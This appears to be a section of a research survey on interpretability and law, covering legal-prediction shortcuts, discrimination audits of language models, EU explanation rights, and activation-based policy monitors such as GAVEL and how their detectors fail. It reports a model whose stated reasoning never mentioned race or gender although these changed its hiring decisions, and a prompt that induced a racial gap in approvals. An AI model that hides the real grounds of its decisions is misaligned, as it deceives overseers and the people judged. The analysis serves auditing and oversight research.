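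The experts' labels also depend on a view of the law. The experts marked a quarrel before an attack as irrelevant because it is not the direct reason for the verdict, although it can matter for intent or provocation. Courts also respond to legally irrelevant facts. *Judge AI* (2026) describes experiments in which US federal judges tended to favour sympathetic defendants even though sympathy had no legal bearing on the case, while GPT-4o followed the law more strictly. A model would need to use sympathy to predict judges' decisions but should ignore it when applying the law, so researchers have to decide which task the model is for before they call a feature's use spurious.

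### Phrases that give away the outcome

Studies of legal prediction often use published judgments, which courts write after they have decided. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much using text written after the decision helps a classifier. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. Language models used each judgment to write a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. From these, the classifier predicted a win, a loss or another outcome.

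Watson and colleagues' main classifier used TF-IDF on 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these (4%), such as "claimant failed to", as giving away the outcome. They trained and tested the classifier with and without the flagged phrases, on 1,128 claims whose outcomes a human expert had labelled. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

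| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

A classifier that always predicted a loss would score about 22 if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection. Law PhD students who saw the same descriptions and summaries scored about 51. The flagged phrases are therefore nearly sufficient for the trained classifier's performance but hardly necessary, because other phrases carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues take the 1.4-point drop to 60.85 as evidence that the classifier relies on the flagged phrases. The drop is evidence of this only if it would recur on other claims, and it is no larger than the sampling error of a single score on this many claims.

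The evidence that the classifier can predict outcomes legitimately once the leaks are removed depends on how accurately the leaks were flagged. A law professor and a PhD student independently checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model's judgments matched the student's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. Some flagged phrases may be harmless, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which seems to name a type of claim that a claimant would know in advance. Other phrases may leak the outcome without being flagged, and the retrained classifier could still be using them.

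All of these features are phrases in a text. The study doesn't examine any language model's activations, so it can't show whether a latent responds to such phrases. It does show how a search for latents in real judgments could go wrong. Zhang and Ashley want to test their readouts on full court opinions, where a judge may write that the plaintiff "failed to protect" its secrets. A latent could score well for F19 on these opinions by detecting the judge's conclusion, then fail on a client's own account of the facts.

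### Steering moral and legal judgments

There is some evidence from interventions on similar judgments, though not on legal factors. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) ran a pilot study on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 284 pairs of moral prompts, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". They subtracted the model's activations at the last token of one prompt from those of the other and added the difference to ten MLP layers. They then measured how much this shifted the model's preference between words such as "acceptable" and words such as "wrong".

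A shift counted as a success if it went in the expected direction and exceeded 0.078 in log odds, a threshold based on shifts in unrelated prompts. At the best strength, 20.1% of the pairs passed. Changing five neurons in each of two late layers appeared to work much better. This edit produced a "flip" in every pair, and the effect reversed whenever the researchers changed the edit's sign.

These flips can be very small. The threshold for the neurons was only 0.039, which would move an even choice between two words from 50% to 51%. Liga and Yu had also first tested each neuron and set the sign of its change so that it pushed towards "acceptable". If small edits have roughly proportional effects, pushing all the neurons in their chosen directions will nearly always succeed, and reversing the edit will nearly always undo it. They chose the best edit strength using the same prompts on which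 they reported results, and left random directions for future work. The pilot shows that edits to late layers can shift the model's choice of moral words, but not that those neurons represent a moral or legal rule.

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models a case and a legal rule, such as a provision on data protection, and asked whether the case complied. Across the five models, deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of the verdicts, replacing it with a rule from another field changed 8.2%, and turning "must" into "must not" changed 7.0%. The four general-purpose models were right in 90–92% of cases with the rule present, and nearly as often without it.

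A model can give the right verdict without the rule if it can infer the verdict from the description of the case, or if it learned the rule in training. The prompts also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the decisive clause was sometimes missing. The low rates therefore don't prove that the models ignore the rules in the prompt. In cases where deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one, replacing it changed 73–100% of the verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models track the rule where it matters. But selecting cases where one edit changed the verdict also selects cases where the model was nearly undecided, and almost any edit could change those verdicts.

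They also subtracted the models' average activations for non-compliant cases from those for compliant cases, which gave a direction that predicts the verdict. Changing the rule moved the activations along this direction by only 13–23% of their usual distance from zero. They then steered two models along it, in the cases where no change to the rule had changed the verdict. Accuracy stayed between 91.7% and 92.8% in both models, and no steering setting improved it significantly.

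This failure is weak evidence about whether the models use the rules. Steering towards "compliant" pushes every case the same way, so it can correct some wrong verdicts only by risking right ones, even if the model relies on the direction completely. An interchange intervention would be more informative. In this test, a researcher copies the activations at the rule's tokens from a run with a different rule and checks whether the verdict changes to the one the new rule requires. She would probably have to write the cases herself, because removing the rule changed all four general-purpose models' verdicts from right to wrong in only six of the thousands of cases that Sadhu and colleagues sampled.

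## Rules about what a model may use

Some laws restrict the grounds for a decision as well as the decision itself. An employer may reject an applicant because she lacks experience, but not because she is a woman, and the rejection letter may be the same in both cases. Whether a language model follows such a rule depends on what information it used to produce its output. If it used the applicant's sex, that use is spurious even if the model identified her sex correctly, because the rule forbids acting on it.

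### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) describes. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact is when a seemingly neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without a sound justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, for example, a company required a high school diploma for promotion. This disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the job.

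Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, argue that the core of disparate treatment is causal and the core of disparate impact is statistical. They write a decision as O = s(X, A), where X is the input that represents the protected attribute and A stands for all other inputs. The two standards then require:

Causal: P(refuse | set X to "woman") ≈ P(refuse | set X to "man")

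Statistical: P(refuse | women) ≈ P(refuse | men)

The causal comparison changes X and keeps the other inputs fixed, while the statistical one is between actual women and actual men, who may also differ in income or education. Datta and colleagues deliberately leave out intent and the many exceptions in the legal tests.

A decision rule can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a credit score above 600, and 60% of men and 40% of women score that high. Changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision, but women's approval rate is 67% of men's, which is below the 80% standard that courts have used in employment cases. If the bank lowers the cutoff for women until the rates are equal, it meets the statistical standard, but sex now decides the outcome for anyone between the two cutoffs.

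The causal comparison resembles an intervention on a latent. But a language model usually has no separate input for sex or race and has to infer them from the text, so most audits change the applicant's name. Salinas and colleagues point out that this measures the effect of names, not of race itself, so they treat the results as possible evidence of disparate impact. Some legal scholars disagree. Changing a latent for race while keeping the name would come closer to the causal comparison, if the latent tracks only race.

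### Why a correct latent is not enough

Even if a latent is active on every application from a woman and on none from a man, we cannot tell from this whether the loan model discriminates, because the later layers may not use the latent. We cannot tell from equal approval rates either, as the example of the bank with two cutoffs shows.

Neural networks can learn something like the two cutoffs. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to recognise attributes such as smiling, with a penalty for giving positive answers to one group more often than the other. They then fitted linear probes for the protected attribute to the last layer, to measure how easily the groups could be told apart there. A stronger penalty went with a more accurate probe in 71 of 72 pairs of target and protected attributes, and the relationship was statistically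 significant in 62.

To find out what this information might be for, they built a second kind of classifier that adjusts for the group openly:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

Here f scores the target attribute, g estimates the person's group as a number near 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if F is positive. Suppose f is −0.2, a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is −0.1. Then F is 0.2 for someone in group 1 and −0.3 for someone in group 0, so two people with the same f get opposite answers.

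On some tasks, this formula closely reproduced the decisions of the classifiers trained with the penalty. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that those classifiers also treat people differently by group, and that many uses of them are likely to be unlawful in the US. They cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. The amendment bans different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment-related tests, even for affirmative action. EU law allows more room for such corrections.

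Their evidence goes beyond decodability because it includes a match with the classifiers' decisions. But they did not change the activations, so another mechanism could produce the same decisions. They acknowledge that networks trained to make the protected attribute unreadable may behave differently.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues did change the activations. They introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents behind a classifier's answers and ablates the irrelevant ones. They trained a classifier on the activations of the small model Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not indicate whether the classifier was supposed to use profession or gender.

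They found a circuit of 67 latents that explained the classifier's accuracy on this data. For each latent, they looked at the texts that activated it and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and set these to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

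| Classifier | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
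| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column treats "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so 50% means the answers do not follow gender. From the first two columns, we can calculate that the original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses, who break it. After the ablation, the figures were 92.5% and 84.5%.

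The original classifier therefore relied heavily on gender, and the ablated latents accounted for most of this effect. The result concerns the 55 latents as a group, so any one of them may have had no effect. It is also an easy case, with one small model, two professions and a property that everyone agrees is irrelevant. A reviewer would find it harder to judge a latent for career breaks, because career breaks relate to both experience and sex.

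Ablating one unit at a time can miss a group's combined effect. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) zeroed the 100 top-ranked units in each of three parts of the model, one unit at a time. None of these ablations lowered the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by more than 2.38%, and about half raised it. The model could still rely heavily on an association that it stores redundantly.

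### Race in mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a model whose decisions looked fair. They tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, and 12 of those decisions favoured the White name.

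The activations nevertheless differed between the two groups. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference at the last token and found that it grew through the layers, reaching a length of about 1,200 just before the final layer. They then added multiples of this average difference to the activations of 32 approved applicants with White names. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all approvals into refusals. For refused applicants, adding or subtracting multiples of the difference produced hardly any approvals. In Qwen 2.5 14B, steering worked best on approved applicants with Black names instead.

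They conclude that the model holds information about race that is relevant to its decisions, although its outputs are fair. Steering along this direction can change a decision, but the steering was 40 times the average difference, far more than a change of name produces. Swapping the name, which is the same experiment at ordinary strength, changed 1.5% of decisions.

In a control, differences between names from the same racial group flipped far fewer decisions. These differences were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number changed the activations less. For a fair comparison, all the vectors would need the same length. Another test has the same problem, because the difference from layer 46 is much longer to begin with. Inserted at layer 24, it flipped every approval at a multiplier of only 10.

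Their prompt experiment is better evidence that the model can use race at normal activation strengths. They searched for instructions that would create a racial gap in approval rates without asking for racial discrimination. The most effective one told the model to consider the applicant's name and region as signs of "social credibility". With that prompt, approval rates were 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. Two other prompts, which did not mention names, produced gaps of about 8 and 2 points. A finding that a model does not use race therefore holds only for the kinds of instructions tested.

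Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for individual latents behind the difference, using Gemma Scope 2 at four layers. The latents that differed most between the groups had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many latents, or SAEs with about 16,000 latents may be too small to isolate it. An auditor who searched only for a latent labeled "race" would have missed that the model distinguishes the groups.

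### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in hiring. Several commercial and open models treated similar candidates nearly equally when given simple prompts that warned against bias. When the prompts also described a real company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

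They then edited the activations of the open models. For each attribute, they found the direction u that separates the two groups in a set of artificial examples, and moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups' averages:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the projections on u average 3 for one group and 1 for the other, b is 2, and the edit sets every activation's projection to exactly 2. This edit was applied at every layer and token, for race and gender together. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5.

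This is better evidence of use than strong steering, because the edit moves activations to a typical value instead of far beyond it. The gaps existed in unedited runs and mostly disappeared when the two groups became indistinguishable along these directions. The edit also worked when only a college affiliation suggested the candidate's race, although the directions came from examples with no such affiliations. The directions therefore represent more than particular names, but they could still include correlates of race, such as assumptions about social background. As a side effect, the edit lowered one model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.7 points.

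Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Asking a model for its reasons is therefore a poor way to check whether it used information that a rule forbids.

An edit that works in one setting may fail in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used distributed alignment search to find a "race subspace" in two smaller models. They reduced the bias of Gemma 2B by 37–57% by replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races. A subspace learned on university admissions also helped with hiring, but the method could fail when they changed the wording of the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race. Gemma's subspace had 500 of the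 model's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained much besides race.

### Which effects the law permits

Removing every effect of a protected attribute may go further than the law requires. If women in some population have less work experience, an employer who selects for experience will hire fewer women, and may be able to justify this as a business necessity. *PopResume* (2026) separates the effect of a protected attribute on résumé scores into one path through qualifications, such as education and work experience, and another through proxies, such as names and addresses.

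*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes a method that lets the user choose which causal effects to remove. In one example, a model writes profiles of job applicants, and the user removes the direct effect of sex on salary but keeps the effect that runs through education. The method uses a causal diagram of the population and does not intervene on activations.

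The same distinction matters for experiments on latents. Suppose a later layer of the loan model normally uses an early layer's latent for "woman" to estimate how long the applicant will stay in her job. If a researcher switches off that latent, the change in the model's answer includes the effect of the revised estimate. To measure only the direct effect of sex, the researcher would hold the estimate at its original value. Neither experiment can settle whether the law allows the bank to use the estimate.

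### The right to an explanation in EU law

EU law gives people a right to learn why an automated decision went against them. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this provision on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for about 10 euros a month following an automated credit assessment.

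The Court held that the person must receive a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

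Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including most systems for hiring and credit scoring. A person has this right when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers these harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

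Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter but relies on its definition of a high-risk system, so anyone who wants to use the right should check the current text of both.

#### Could evidence from latents meet this standard?

The best argument for using latents is that the Court asked for the principles *actually* applied, and the 63 résumés show that a model's own account of its reasons does not establish these. An intervention can reveal that a decision depended on something the model inferred but the application never stated, such as race inferred from a college affiliation. It also shows how the result would have differed if something else had been the case, which is the kind of information the Court described.

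But the Court referred to changes in the person's data, and a company can test the effect of those without examining the model's internals. If the bank reruns an application with a monthly income of 3,000 euros instead of 2,400 and the refusal becomes an approval, it can tell the applicant that the higher income would have changed the result. That explanation is easier to understand than a list of latents and doesn't depend on how people have labeled them. A list of several hundred latents with their strengths would resemble the complex formula that the Court found insufficient.

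Evidence from latents must also concern the specific decision being explained. An average effect over many applications does not explain one refusal, so the bank would have to repeat the intervention on the applicant's own file. If the SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation, the explanation may omit the deciding factor. Latents also cannot provide the explanation of the system's role in the procedure that Article 86 calls for, because that role includes what the bank's staff did with the output.

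Latents are therefore more useful for checking an explanation than for giving one. The bank could explain the refusal by citing income and debts, and an authority could then test whether an inferred property, such as ethnic origin, also affected the decision. The test would need ordinary activation strengths and suitable controls, as in the better experiments above.

### Written policies over activations

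Companies also write rules of their own about what a model should not do. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, express such rules as conditions on a model's activations. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, creating content for the user, or discussing payment tools. A detector estimates from the activations which elements are present, and a rule combines the results with AND, OR and NOT. Their rule against phishing messages, which trick people into revealing information or clicking harmful links, is:

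refuse if *creating content* AND (*telling someone to click* OR *telling someone to grant something* OR *personal information*)

The formal version of this rule uses "provide or give" instead of "grant", which is a separate element in their list. An auditor of the policy would have to decide which was meant. A written rule has the advantage of making such a discrepancy visible, whereas a single classifier for "phishing" would contain no comparable statement to check.

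#### How the detectors learn

Rozenfeld and colleagues collect a few hundred threatening sentences to train a detector for threats. They instruct the model to think about making threats while revising each sentence, and record its activations as it writes the revision, because they found that activations recorded while the model read the sentences gave a weak signal. They then train a small recurrent network to recognise all 23 elements from the outputs of the attention layers.

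Each training example counts as positive for one element and negative for all the others. This keeps the collections of examples independent, so people can share and reuse them, but it makes some labels wrong. One example sentence, "You will regret this unless you pay me", contains a demand for money as well as a threat. Despite the wrong labels, the detector often found several elements together, and 54% of the harmful conversations it caught had tokens with more than one element.

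#### Detection and false alarms

The main test used conversations written by GPT-4.1 for nine kinds of misuse. Each kind had 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics. Another 50 harmful conversations of each kind were used beforehand to set the detectors' thresholds. The table gives results for GAVEL on Mistral 7B and for two alternatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations and the share of harmless ones that a method classifies correctly.

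| Method | Phishing: balanced accuracy | Phishing: false alarms | All nine: balanced accuracy | All nine: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.97 | 0% | 0.96 | 0% |
| One activation classifier per kind of misuse | 0.82 | 35% | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 0.99 | 0% | 0.93 | 3% |

The percentages are rounded, and GAVEL raised false alarms in 2% of the harmless conversations about elections and tax. The comparison with the second row supports combining narrower elements, because both methods read activations. However, a filter that reads only the text did slightly better on phishing. GPT-4.1 also wrote the examples that trained the detectors, so the test conversations may resemble the training data more than real ones would.

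GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8% of ordinary conversations in one public collection and 0.8% in another. The higher rate would be a serious problem in practice because misuse is rare. If 10 of 10,000 conversations involved phishing, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct at that rate.

#### How errors combine in a rule

Errors in single detectors carry over to a rule that combines them, as in the phishing rule. Suppose each detector reports its element 90% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent, and that all errors are independent. If none of the elements in the brackets is present, the chance that at least one of the three detectors there wrongly reports one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

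| Conversation | Calculation | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing with one of the three bracketed elements | 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95²) | 82% |
| Harmless writing task with none of the three | 0.9 × (1 − 0.95³) | 13% |
| Conversation with no element of the rule | 0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) | 0.7% |

Requiring both elements makes the rule miss more phishing than either detector would alone, but it nearly eliminates false alarms in conversations that contain neither element. It protects much less against false alarms when the user has a harmless writing task, because half of the condition is already met. Many people use language models for writing, so this may be the most important case.

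Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. If a mention of a bank account wrongly triggers the detectors on both sides of the AND, the chance of an alarm in the last row could approach 5%. Long conversations also make false alarms more likely, because an element usually counts as present if the detector finds it anywhere in the conversation. With an independent error rate of 0.1% per five-token segment, a detector would wrongly report an absent element in 9.5% of conversations with 100 segments and 63% of those with 1,000. Errors in neighbouring segments are probably related, which would lower these figures, but a threshold suited to short conversations may still be wrong for long ones.

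#### Detection does not show use

GAVEL's detectors are probes, so they show only that an element can be decoded from the model's activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues say that activation monitoring reveals what a model is actually doing, but they did not change an element and observe the effect. A detector for threats could respond because the model is writing a threat or because it is summarising one.

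For a rule against phishing, this may not matter much. The company wants to stop a certain kind of text, and a detector that reliably fires on such text is useful even if the model ignores what it detects. It matters more for a ban on discrimination. GAVEL has an element for ethnic and racial identity, so a bank could write a rule that raises an alarm if the model assesses an application AND represents the applicant's ethnicity. The alarm would go off whenever an application revealed the applicant's ethnicity, even if the model based its decision entirely on income.

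### Extracting rules by ablation

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, work in the opposite direction. Their method, MechaRule, starts from parts of the model that affect the output and then looks for a rule that describes when they do. For arithmetic, it has four steps:

1. Find simple conditions that predict whether the model answers correctly, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A language model proposes many of the conditions.
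2. Use these conditions to select contrasting problems, and shortlist the parts of the model that seem to matter for them.
3. Replace groups of these parts with their average values. If a group changes enough answers, split it and repeat, down to single units.
4. For each influential unit, learn a rule that predicts which answers change when that unit is ablated.

The units are coordinates of the vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream, although Sovrano and colleagues call them neurons. A unit counts as influential if ablating it changes at least about 20% of the answers in one of the contrasting sets.

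In Qwen2-7B, which solved 71.8% of the arithmetic problems, 135 units were influential. For 114 of these, the extracted rule predicted the changes on new problems with a correlation of at least 0.70. The share was lower across all six combinations of model and task, at 399 of 1,749 units. Scrambling the conditions from the first step reduced this number to 124, so sensible conditions help considerably.

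For every problem that Qwen2-7B solved, ablating at least one of the 135 units made the answer wrong. For 72.8% of its errors, ablating at least one made the answer right. The unit that changes the answer can differ from problem to problem, so a single edit would not necessarily correct 72.8% of the errors.

The search is fast but incomplete. In the cases where Sovrano and colleagues could also test every shortlisted unit, the search needed about 2% as many ablations. It found 129 of the 133 units with the strongest effects, but only 66% of all influential units. An auditor could not rely on it to show that no unit makes a decision depend on race, because it might miss a unit with a moderate effect.

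MechaRule bases each rule on changes in the output, so it provides evidence about whether the model uses a unit, which GAVEL does not. As Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge, this evidence is about whether the unit is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. A rule such as "ablation matters when the result is between 175 and 200" describes when a unit is needed, but not what the unit computes or how the model reaches its answer.

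An extracted rule also doesn't determine what the model is allowed to use. If ablating a unit in the loan model changed decisions only for women with incomes below 30,000, MechaRule could extract a rule that accurately describes this pattern. The bank would still have to consult the law to learn that the pattern is forbidden, and run further tests to find out whether the unit responds to the applicants' sex or to something correlated with it, such as part-time work.
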